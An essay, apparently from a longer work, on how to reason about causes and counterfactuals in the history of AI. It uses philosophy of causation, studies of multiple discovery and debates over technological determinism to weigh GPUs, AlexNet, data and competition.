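Suppose we want to explain why a neural network beat older methods at recognising photographs by 2013. One sufficient set of conditions includes GPUs, labelled photographs and people who knew how to train networks. Another includes the same photographs and people, but a large cluster of CPUs replaces the GPUs. GPUs were still a real cause, because the first set would not have been sufficient without them. A condition is necessary if it appears in every sufficient set. A large collection of examples probably does, since no known method would have learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object from a few dozen pictures.

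Mackie adds that when we say A caused a result, we usually imply that no other sufficient set of conditions was present at the time. That is doubtful for GPUs. Before the 2012 contest, Google had already used a CPU cluster to show that large networks could sort photographs, though this had not won over the field. It is therefore more plausible that GPUs caused the field to change its mind than that they caused the first good result.

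Two sets of causes, each enough to produce the outcome, can also share a cause. In Mackie's example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who catches balls behind the batsman and also bats well, is injured. The team loses because he cannot bat and because his substitute drops a catch. Either failure would have been enough, but the injury caused both. Smaller transistors played a similar role in AI, since they made both gaming cards and Google's cluster possible. A historian who compares only GPUs with CPUs would miss this shared cause.

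### Causal strength

Mackie's account identifies causes but does not rank them. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, measures a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a stated alternative:

causal strength = E(C1, W) − E(C0, W)

E is the amount of the effect, C1 is the actual level of the cause, and C0 is its level in the alternative. W is the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms. For example, to find out how much a kick accelerated a ball, we compare the ball's acceleration with and without the kick, in the same wind. If the effect is something that either happens or doesn't, E is its probability.

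How much GPUs contributed depends on the alternative we compare them with, which might be that nobody ever made them or that they arrived five years later. We can measure the effect as the number of years, by the end of 2022, since vision researchers turned to neural networks. That number is 10 if we date the change to the end of 2012. If CPUs doubled in value for money every two years, they would have made up a 3.9-fold disadvantage to GPUs in 3.9 years and a 50-fold one in 11.3 years.

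| Alternative (C0) | Strength if GPUs were 3.9 times as fast | Strength if GPUs were 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No GPUs | 10 − 6.1 = 3.9 years | 10 − 0 = 10 years |
| GPUs five years later | 10 − 6.1 = 3.9 years | 10 − 5 = 5 years |

With the smaller speed advantage, late GPUs would have been no better than none, because CPUs would have been fast enough by 2016, a year before the GPUs arrived. With the larger advantage, GPUs are twice as strong a cause when the alternative is no GPUs as when it is late GPUs. All four figures assume that the same photographs were online and the same people were still interested, which becomes less likely the longer the wait.

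GPUs have causal strength only in comparison with some alternative. Northcott points out that this doesn't make their strength a matter of opinion. Two people who compare GPUs with the same alternative should get the same answer, just as two people standing in the same place should get the same compass bearing to a landmark.

An explanation depends on a second comparison, between what happened and what might have happened instead. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton is supposed to have replied that it was because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks and not other businesses, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Similarly, AlexNet helps to explain why vision researchers changed their minds in 2012 and not 2014. It does much less to explain why they changed their minds in the 2010s and not the 1990s, which chips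 and photographs explain better.

Northcott disputes the view, held by some historians, that deep, structural causes always matter more than particular decisions. He gives the example of a government with 30 possible policies, five of them radical. Investors threaten to withhold their money, which rules out the radical policies, and a minister then chooses one of the other 25. The threat explains why the policy is not radical, while the minister's choice explains why it is this particular moderate policy. The transformer fits this pattern fairly well. The chips of 2017 were better suited to designs that process many words at once, which helps to explain why the LSTM lost ground. But the convolutional designs ByteNet and ConvS2S also suited those chips, so to explain why attention won instead, we have to look at what the group at Google did and how well it worked.

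### When the strengths add up to too much

Suppose that chips and data are both required for an effect of 10.

| | No data | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **No chips** | 0 | 0 |
| **Chips** | 0 | 10 |

The strength of chips when data is present is 10 − 0 = 10, and the strength of data when chips are present is also 10. These add up to 20, although the whole effect is only 10, because removing either cause removes the same 10.

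Northcott gives the Battle of Waterloo as an example, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Each army then gets full credit for the victory, even if the British had ten times as many soldiers. He makes the same point with invented numbers for three causes of the Nazi rise to power. If the probability of a Nazi government was 0.8, and would have been 0.1 without mass unemployment, 0.2 without Hitler's charisma and 0.3 without widespread antisemitism, subtracting each of these from 0.8 gives strengths of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The strengths add up to 1.8, more than twice the original probability of 0.8.

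One historian can therefore credit GPUs with nearly all of the progress since 2012, another can credit data with nearly all of it, and both can be right. Their claims conflict only if shares of credit must add up to 100%. Real causes often interact less completely than in this example, as when the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Even then, their shares can add up to more than 100%.

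People who want shares that add up can use the Shapley value, the average over all orders that Erdil and Besiroglu applied to image networks. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For chips and data it gives:

| Order | Added by chips | Added by data |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, then data | 0 | 10 |
| Data, then chips | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 |

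The shares add up to 10, and neither cause gets extra credit for being counted last. This is useful for dividing a prize or comparing one network with another.

But losing chips would have meant a loss of 10, not 5, so the Shapley value would badly mislead a government deciding whether to protect its chip supply. The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. If we count GPUs and the software to program them as two causes, both required, each of the three causes gets 3.3. The share for data falls from 5 to 3.3, although the history is the same and the causal strength of data is still 10.

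The Shapley value also doesn't show how replaceable a cause was unless we include the substitute in the calculation. Suppose CPUs, with the same data, would have achieved 7 of the 10. The strength of GPUs compared with CPUs is then 3, and the strength of data is still 10. The Shapley values become 1.5 for GPUs and 8.5 for data.

Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, criticises a related measure by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, also from game theory. It is the share of possible routes to an outcome that include a given cause. If a network could have won with GPUs and photographs or with CPUs and photographs, photographs would score 100% and GPUs 50%. Northcott objects that such a measure cannot handle effects that vary in amount, and that it does not show what would have happened if somebody had changed the cause. The Shapley value can handle effects that vary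 in amount, but it shares the second weakness.

### Causes with a backup

Causal strength can also seem too low. If Krizhevsky had not entered the 2012 contest, the group in Lugano or another one might have produced a similar result before long. His entry may therefore have a strength close to zero for an outcome such as vision researchers using neural networks by 2020. Yet researchers did change their minds when they saw his network win.

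Causes also differ in how easily a change in circumstances would break their link to the effect, as Woodward (2006) explains in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*. If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it, her throw is an insensitive cause, because the bottle would also have broken if she had thrown the rock a minute later, in colder weather or in a different blouse. Now suppose that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches, he throws and the bottle breaks. The scratch made a difference, since the bottle wouldn't have broken without it, but it is a sensitive cause because it wouldn't have led to the bottle breaking if Billy had stayed at home.

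Woodward takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets one candidate a job, so another candidate has to take a job elsewhere. As a result, people marry different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, and their deaths depend on the letter. But few people would say that Lewis killed them, because almost any change along the way would have meant that the deaths did not depend on the letter. If someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, only a remarkable accident could prevent the death.

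A cause can be insensitive even if it has a backup. Woodward distinguishes the claim that the effect would happen if the cause did from the claim that the effect would not happen if the cause did not. A backup makes the second claim false, but sensitivity depends mainly on whether the first would still be true in other circumstances. Faster matrix multiplication made neural networks cheaper to train no matter who ran Nvidia or what the networks were for, so it was an insensitive cause, even though another chip could have supplied the same speed.

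AlexNet's influence on the founding of OpenAI is closer to Lewis's letter, because it depended on Krizhevsky agreeing to Sutskever's idea, Google buying their company, and Sutskever being willing to leave Google. Woodward suggests breaking such a chain into less sensitive steps. It is not surprising that rich companies make offers to a successful researcher, or that new laboratories try to hire him. A historian can defend each step without claiming that the 2012 contest made OpenAI likely.

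No single test settles which changes in circumstances a causal link must survive to count as robust. Woodward thinks people ignore changes that seem far-fetched, such as a steel wall in front of the bottle, but disagree about which ones are far-fetched. He recommends naming the changes we have in mind. "The link between GPUs and cheaper training would survive a change of management at Nvidia" is easier to check than "the link is robust".

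### Replaying the tape

Historians also use "contingent" in more than one way. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) found two meanings in the work of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked what would happen if the history of life ran again. Evolution could end differently even from the same starting point, which Beatty calls the unpredictability version, or a different starting point would lead to a different end, which is the causal-dependence version.

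A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever we release it, so its final position has no causal dependence on its starting point. Whales do show causal dependence, according to Gould, because they live in water like fish but still have remnants of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors. Beatty calls a sequence of events contingent when the earlier states were necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but not sufficient for it.

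*Historicity and Explanation* (2019) reports Beatty's plainer terms for the distinction. An event is "contingent per se" if something else might have happened, and later events are "contingent upon" it if they depended on it. Krizhevsky's decision to enter was contingent per se, because he needed persuading. Google's purchase of his company was contingent upon that decision, since the company had little to offer except the people behind a famous result. The eventual use of neural networks in vision depended much less on his decision. Here, a cause counts as contingent only if it was contingent per se and the outcome was contingent upon it.

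Biologists can sometimes test such claims by looking for natural repeats. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues studied anole lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. The islands share none of these species, but the same types recur on each, such as short-legged lizards on twigs and longer-legged ones on tree trunks and the ground. This suggests that the environment shaped the lizards more than their particular ancestors did. AI offers few such repeats. Speech recognition and computer vision both turned to neural networks within a few years, but they were not independent cases, because they used the same chips and Hinton was involved in both.

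### Does "what if" find causes?

In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, Reiss (2009) argues that historians who ask "what if?" usually find factors that made a difference to the outcome. He also argues that a factor can make a difference without being a cause, or be a cause without making a difference.

One of his examples is the Greek victory over the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC. The historian Victor Davis Hanson argues that Western civilisation would not have become dominant without it. But if the Athenians would have escaped to Sicily after a defeat and flourished there, Greek culture would have survived either way. The victory would still have been part of what actually happened, and Reiss would still call it a cause.

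Historians can make the opposite mistake when the change they imagine alters more than one cause. Yuen Foong Khong imagines a prime minister such as Winston Churchill in place of Neville Chamberlain to ask whether a firmer British policy in 1938 could have prevented the Second World War or made it less terrible. But Churchill would probably also have rearmed faster, so any better outcome might have come from stronger armed forces, and the firmer policy might have contributed nothing. The same problem arises if we try to judge what CUDA contributed by imagining Nvidia with a more cautious chief executive. That person might also have spent less on designing chips, so we could not attribute any delay to the absence of CUDA alone.

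Woodward argues that a cause with backups still makes a difference once we hold the backups fixed. If the Athenians could not have escaped to Sicily, the outcome would have depended on the battle. Likewise, if no other group could have trained deep networks on GPUs in 2012, the outcome would have depended on Krizhevsky. This deals with Reiss's example, but it requires historians to know what the backups were and to say when they are ignoring them.

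In *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2024) answers the problem about Chamberlain by asking historians to imagine a change that affects only the cause in question, which Woodward calls an intervention. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause a storm. Historians can likewise imagine Chamberlain refusing Hitler's demands with the army he had, or Nvidia cancelling only CUDA and keeping its designers. Virmajoki does not require the change to be likely. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated how the United States would have developed without railways and found that little would have been different. He did not have to show that Americans might have decided against building any.

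Virmajoki's approach is better for finding out what a cause contributed. It cannot show that the cause was contingent, because that also depends on how easily the cause might have been absent, which Khong was investigating when he looked for other possible prime ministers. Reiss himself doesn't think historians should give up their method. They often want to know how much a person or decision mattered, or whether a policy works, and difference-making is what counts for those purposes.

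### Keeping the speculation under control

In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up rules for counterfactual history, which critics have long dismissed as a parlour game. The best-known rule is to rewrite as little of history as possible. Virmajoki takes this to mean that the imagined change, and every step from it to its result, should fit what we know about the period. For example, Tetlock and Belkin reject the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba in 1962 if the Soviet Union had not sent missiles there, because American leaders had already ruled out an invasion.

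Before we ask what would have happened if Nvidia had given up on general-purpose computing, we should say exactly what changes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found that nobody could predict the Soviet response to an unspecified American attack on Cuba, because the Soviets might have responded differently to an air strike that killed several hundred soldiers than to an invasion with tens of thousands of casualties. "Nvidia stops developing CUDA at the end of 2009 but continues to sell gaming cards" is precise enough to work with. It also fits the record, since demand for CUDA was weak at the time.

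The next step is to state the general rule that connects the change to its result, and to look for evidence of it. We might assume that programmers who lose a tool move to the next best one. Researchers wrote neural network programs for graphics cards before CUDA, which lends this some support. If the rule is right, the likely result is a delay.

We should also keep chains of counterfactual reasoning short. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, five steps together have a 33% chance. We can therefore be more confident in a claim that Nvidia's choice delayed AlexNet by a year than in a claim about who would be leading AI in 2026 if Nvidia had chosen differently.

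Niall Ferguson proposes a stricter rule, that historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time considered. Virmajoki objects that few late nineteenth-century physicists expected fundamental changes in their subject, yet the changes came. Similarly, hardly any vision researchers in 2009 expected their methods to become obsolete soon, so Ferguson's rule might have excluded what actually happened.

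### Hindsight

Knowing how a story ended makes the ending seem more likely. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group what had happened, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the facts in the account.

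| Outcome | Average estimate by students who had not heard the result | By students who believed this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students also rated facts that pointed to the reported outcome as more relevant. In later experiments Fischhoff asked people who had heard an outcome to answer as if they hadn't, and they still gave it too high a probability.

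Readers today know that neural networks later succeeded, so they may wonder how vision researchers missed the importance of the 2010 handwriting record. Documents from the time can partly correct for this hindsight. For example, the cool reception of ImageNet in 2009 shows that informed people did not foresee what followed. But their doubts do not prove that success was unlikely, since they may have misjudged the evidence.

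### Looking only at what succeeded

Hinton persisted with neural networks for a long time and succeeded, but to test whether science needs stubborn people, we would also have to count the stubborn people whose ideas never worked. If nine out of ten successful research programmes had a determined champion, and so did nine out of ten failures, we could not use determination to predict which programmes would succeed.

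Failures are harder to find than successes, but AI has some that help show which causes were not enough on their own. Intel had money and excellent factories, but it abandoned its Larrabee graphics chip. Capsule networks had a famous inventor, Geoffrey Hinton, but have not replaced the standard design. The protein-prediction contest CASP had shared data and public scores for decades before neural networks greatly improved its results. A historian who studied only ImageNet might therefore give contests too much credit.

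### Lightning and oxygen

When lightning sets a forest on fire, people blame the lightning and ignore the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas propose that people imagine other ways the event could have gone and choose the cause most strongly correlated with the effect across those possibilities. Oxygen is there whether or not the forest burns, so its correlation with fire is weak.

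Quillien and Lucas illustrate the idea with a game in which a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. In the first box one ball in ten is green, and in the second four in ten are blue. The player wins only by drawing both a green ball and a blue one. If people imagined many games according to these odds, winning would have a correlation of 0.61 with drawing green and 0.25 with drawing blue. The green ball would seem the more important cause of a win because it is rarer, although the player needed both. Quillien and Lucas think people also favour possibilities close to what really happened, which changes these correlations.

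This habit is useful to a fire service, which can prevent sparks but can't remove oxygen, but it misleads historians who conclude that the familiar conditions did not matter. AlexNet was a surprise, while transistors had been shrinking for decades, so popular histories cover the bedroom in Toronto in much more detail than improvements in chip factories. By Northcott's measure, shrinking transistors could have had far greater causal strength than AlexNet.

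Historians can choose between such causes by asking, as Mackie does, which cases they are comparing. "What causes influenza?" may mean what distinguishes people who catch it from everybody else, in which case the answer is a virus. Among people who have all been exposed to the virus, the answer must be something else, such as weaker resistance. AI research in 2012 differed from AI research in 1998 mainly in its chips and photographs. Other university laboratories in 2012 had access to the same chips and photographs as Toronto, but Krizhevsky and Sutskever differed in knowing how to train a large network and thinking it was worth trying.

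## Would it have happened anyway?

Krizhevsky and Sutskever were unusual in 2012, but someone else might soon have tried the same thing. Whether AI's progress would have happened anyway is really four questions: whether it would have happened at all, when, in what form, and through whose work. An event can be almost inevitable in one of these respects and depend on luck in another.

The telephone is a standard example. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. Kelly writes in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that at least three other people had already built working models. Without Bell, a different company would have supplied telephones at about the same time.

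| Question | The telephone | Neural networks in computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| Would it have come at all? | Almost certainly | Very probably, given fast chips and large labelled collections |
| When? | Within a few years of 1876 | Perhaps two to four years later without AlexNet |
| In what form? | Uncertain, since designs differed | Probably convolution on GPUs, though not necessarily on two gaming cards |
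| By whose hand? | Bell's, narrowly | Krizhevsky's, after some persuasion |

The form of an invention often varies more than its purpose. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and the bulbs had different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly concludes that some kind of electric bulb was inevitable, though not Edison's particular one.

### The case for inevitability

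Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. At least six men, for instance, claimed to have run the first electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that this invention may have been inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They held that an invention will come when its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is, but that nobody can predict it.

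In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) agreed that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. He pointed out that this idea also had many discoverers, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

Merton also considered multiple discovery the norm, although it is usually assumed to be a curiosity. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". One explanation is that scientists usually drop a problem when they hear that somebody else has solved it, so the second discovery never appears in the record. Another is that some people never publish. For example, other scientists later repeated many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish had left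 unpublished in his notebooks.

If every discovery made only once counts as an interrupted multiple, no list of discoveries could prove Merton wrong. Surveys offer an independent check. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether others had ever anticipated their work. According to Kelly, 46% said it had happened once or twice and 16% said three times or more. This is good evidence that duplication is common, although scientists who feel they have done the same work may have done rather different things.

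### A thousand apples

The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to test whether chance could produce such lists. Imagine a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one at random. Some apples will have several hands on them and some will have none. If an average of m people reach for each apple, then

chance that exactly k people grab a given apple = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

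This is the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. Here the mean, m, is 1. Merton had collected 264 multiple discoveries, and the model happens to predict the same total.

| People making the discovery | Expected number out of 1,000 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
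| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Simonton found the same general pattern in a much larger collection of cases (1,546 by Kelly's count). He also found that the most prominent scientists took part in the most discoveries that others also made independently. The physicist Lord Kelvin was involved in 30. Great scientists therefore make many discoveries, some of which others would have made anyway.

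These statistics are weaker evidence of inevitability than people often suppose. In the model, 368 of the 1,000 apples stay on the tree, so more than a third of the possible discoveries can go unmade even when discoverers are interchangeable. If another 1,000 people reach up every decade, 14% of the apples remain after two decades and under 1% after five. A discovery can therefore be almost certain to happen eventually, even though its date depends largely on chance.

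The model also fails for the largest multiples. It predicts one case of six or more discoverers, but Merton's list has 11. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same excess in Simonton's collection, in records of protein structures and in a large set of scientific papers. It concludes that multiple discoveries are not independent events, but breakthroughs are still inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

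If more discoveries than expected were made independently by many people, some discoveries may attract more researchers than others. Suppose an average of 1.8 people pursue each discovery in the more popular half and 0.2 pursue each one in the less popular half. The overall average is still 1, but now 49% of the discoveries are never made. Popular discoveries become more likely to be made than if interest were spread evenly, and unpopular ones less likely. Neural networks were unpopular for many years, so an average taken over all of science may be a poor guide to them.

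### Finding multiples by computer

Li and colleagues searched for multiples with a measure called the disruption index:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite a new paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 80, 10 and 110, D is 0.35, which means researchers have largely stopped citing the older work alongside the new. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 influential papers with a D above 0.2. They counted papers with the same most-cited reference as one multiple discovery.

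This method can miss real multiples. Suppose the new paper cites a second paper that reports the same discovery. Later researchers will often cite both, and the formula counts them as still relying on the older literature. If 60 of the 80 cite both papers, D falls from 0.35 to −0.25. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes this problem and adds that a single missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other.

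The method can also find multiples that were not independent. One of Li and colleagues' main examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's group before he and Crick built their model, and the two papers appeared in the same issue of the same journal. The case suggests that somebody would soon have found the double helix without Watson and Crick, but it isn't evidence that anybody would have found it without the photograph.

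### "The tech tree is discovered, not forged"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this tradition to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. They believe people will arrive at much the same inventions, in a similar order and by similar means, whatever anybody chooses. They accept that bans and subsidies can change the timing, but expect AI to take over all human work eventually.

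Two kinds of evidence suggest that technologies often would have been developed anyway. Independent inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, as when Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for making aluminium in 1886. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, cotton cloth and tax officials.

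Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Recruits may feel better about building something that others would build anyway. This is a reason to check whether the essay's examples are typical, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

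### Missing cases, shared reading and a two-year gap

A list of inventions that several people made independently can't include those that nobody made, and it usually leaves out those that came very late. The French doctor René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up paper, and later made wooden ones. Carpenters could have made a wooden tube thousands of years earlier. To find out how soon inventions appear once they're possible, historians would need a list, which nobody has, of everything that could have been invented at some date, and would then have to count how much of it appeared in the next ten years.

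Rival inventors also read the same books. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Merton included such shared influences in his explanation of simultaneous discovery, since scientists who live far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". Wallace's work shows that the theory did not depend on Darwin, but because both men had read Malthus, it may still have depended on Malthus.

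Teams that work in secret can still draw on the same published research. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately worked out a formula for nuclear chain reactions. They could not read one another's secret work, but all had read the reports on splitting uranium published in 1939. Kelly adds that four of the teams largely ignored the formula as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, but only one of them went on to build a bomb.

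The laboratories in Toronto and Lugano knew each other's papers, and the developers of the first rapid copies of o1 knew about o1. Their convergence is good evidence that no single laboratory was essential by then. It is much weaker evidence about whether the neural network research tradition they shared was bound to survive until 2012.

Societies without contact are a better test, because they could not learn from each other. Their record supports convergence, but only over very long periods. Mesoamericans began to write at least two thousand years after the Mesopotamians. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that they also put wheels on small figures, possibly toys, but never used wheels for transport. He also mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for centuries. If writing can arrive two thousand years later in one society than in another, we can learn little from the convergence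 of civilisations about whether language models had to arrive in the 2020s.

The two-year gap before GPT-4 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Summit, the US government's 2018 supercomputer, could have done the calculations for GPT-4's training in about eleven months at a fifth of its top speed. The compute was therefore available two years earlier than Barnett and colleagues suggest, if the owner was willing to run the machine for that long. Nobody used it this way, partly because few people believed in such large models and partly because some of the methods did not yet exist.

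By 2020 OpenAI was committed to scaling. It had published its scaling law and GPT-3 and was looking for as much compute as it could get. We would expect such a company to use new chips soon after they appeared, whether or not its commitment had been inevitable. The delay before a field commits is more informative. Researchers were running neural networks on GPUs by 2005, but most of the vision field ignored them until 2012.

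### Small events with large effects

Some critics of the essay reply that history is too sensitive to small events for anything to be inevitable. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, there might be no AI industry now.

This shows that even a strong claim of inevitability depends on civilisation surviving. Barnett and colleagues could accept that with little change to their argument, since they claim only to describe history to a first approximation. They deny that small events determine which technologies a surviving civilisation builds, and Petrov's decision is no evidence either way about that.

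The same critics argue that influence is very unequal, with a few people responsible for most of what happens. That is true of science, but influential people can still be replaceable. Kelvin had great influence, and on 30 occasions somebody else made the same discovery. (Biographers have also searched his life more thoroughly than most, which must raise the count.)

The example of movable type is more useful. Chinese printers had it about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it spread faster and had a greater effect in Europe, partly because an alphabet needs far fewer pieces of type than Chinese writing does. Still, a writing system is a lasting condition that affects millions of people, so the example is better evidence that circumstances matter than that small events do.

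Small events such as Krizhevsky's decision to enter the contest seem to have mainly affected who led the field and the timing of progress within a few years. Who leads could greatly affect how companies use AI and how careful they are, even if the technology were much the same.

### Can people steer technology?

Drago objects that societies have often chosen which technologies to develop first. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades before either could compete with coal. The United States put people on the Moon in 1969 although there was no market for it. He describes AI as another case, because Google chose to publish the transformer, donors chose to fund OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT. He thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs and wants companies to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing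 them, so he is not neutral either.

His examples show that determined spending can bring a technology forward. They are weaker evidence that anybody can hold one back, because each added an option without requiring anyone to give one up. The Moon landings also stopped in 1972, after the United States had won the race with the Soviet Union, which suggests that steering technology against the market lasts only as long as somebody pays for it. And "decades" seems too long for AI. Rivals were already close to a transformer and a public chatbot, so those choices probably moved events by a few years at most.

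Drago is more convincing when he says that Barnett and colleagues have made their view impossible to refute. They accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They accept that nobody has cloned a human being, but say the benefits would take many decades to arrive. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they allow any technology that people build to count as irresistible and any that they don't build to count as not very useful. The claim would be testable if its supporters named the decisive technologies in advance and gave dates.

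Another reply to Barnett and colleagues is that they assume countries and companies will keep competing much as they do now. People's ability to act together has changed before and could change again, and a civilisation that could agree on its aims could also choose which technologies to develop.

The history of nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues cite for their own side, gives this reply some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Yet no agreement prevented the first bombs, and the countries that rely on them most have kept them. Rivals can therefore limit a technology with large military advantages after seeing what it does, but it is much less certain that they could agree to forgo one beforehand.

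### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, took a middle position in 2015. He argued that the answer depends on conditions, above all on the scale of the study, so historians who reach different conclusions can both be right. Those who examine an invention closely find people arguing, changing their minds and trying designs that are later abandoned, and they often conclude that society shapes technology, a view called social constructivism. Those who look at whole civilisations over centuries find steady trends towards faster transport and greater energy use.

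He calls his explanation of the large-scale trends military–economic adaptationism. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he cited the old saying that technology only opens a door, and added that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group may ignore a new tool, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the group must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

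This depends on the size of the advantage and the time allowed. Suppose one of two otherwise identical countries adopts a new technology, while the other refuses it and grows by 5% a year.

| Growth of the country that adopts | Its share of the total after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 50% | 50% |
| 10% a year | 61% | 91% |
| 30% a year | 89% | over 99.9% |

If adoption brings no advantage, both ways of life can continue indefinitely. If the advantage is small, a country has decades to resist or find an alternative. If it is very large, a country that refuses soon becomes insignificant unless its rivals refuse too. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, because it assumes that the adopter keeps its lead and that the two countries leave each other alone.

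Dafoe's account fits the later history of AI better than the earlier history. When ChatGPT became popular, Google and others had to respond quickly or risk losing customers, and their managers had few choices. In the 1990s nobody had to work on deep neural networks to survive, because the networks still gave little advantage. Competition can only select from what somebody has already tried, so it explains why companies adopted neural networks once they worked, but not why a few researchers kept working on them before that.

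He also thinks individuals matter at critical moments, when much depends on who is present and which ideas they bring. He gave this as a reason for advising DeepMind's leaders and later joining the company, so the view also justifies his own career. But it fits the history of OpenAI, whose founders acted before competition left them little choice.

### Could anyone change the pace now?

Even Barnett and colleagues accept that people can change the pace. They write that barriers delay a technology, and they are hiring engineers to speed up automation. If extra effort makes automation arrive sooner, withholding effort must delay it. They disagree with their critics about how long a delay could last and whether it could become permanent.

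Their argument implies that one company can delay progress only by about the length of its lead. If the leading laboratory is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work, the frontier stands still for about four months until the rival catches up. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would have advanced nearly five points in that time. The delay would be somewhat longer if the rival had been learning from the leader's models, and shorter if the leader's staff moved to the rival.

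Anyone who thinks small events matter a lot should expect some individual decisions to have much larger effects than this. But nobody can reliably identify those decisions in advance, and if outcomes are that sensitive, an attempt to slow AI could speed it up instead. OpenAI's founders wanted AI to develop more safely than it would under Google, but they probably made large models arrive sooner.

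Drago argues that money and scarce talent can change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, tools that assist workers could improve before systems that replace them. This would change the direction of progress more than its overall speed, and somebody would have to pay for the favoured technology until it could compete.

Dafoe's account suggests focusing on the conditions of competition. He warned that some systems counteract attempts to change them, and he preferred to put effort where its effects would last. Restricting only one company leaves its rivals with a reason to overtake it, which a rule binding all the leading companies removes. A rule can also make the restricted technology less profitable, which weakens the pressure on everyone else to adopt it.

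Enforcement would depend on what the rule covers. Barnett and colleagues recall that the American government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s and failed because the software spread over the internet. A finished AI model can spread the same way if somebody publishes or steals it. But training a new frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, using lithography machines from a single company. Governments that agreed to slow such training could therefore count and inspect the chips. The comparison with encryption doesn't show whether they would agree.

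Whether anyone should slow AI down is a separate question. Barnett and colleagues want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Someone could accept their whole account of history and still want a delay to give people more time to prepare, while someone who thinks a long delay is feasible could oppose it because patients would wait longer for those cures.
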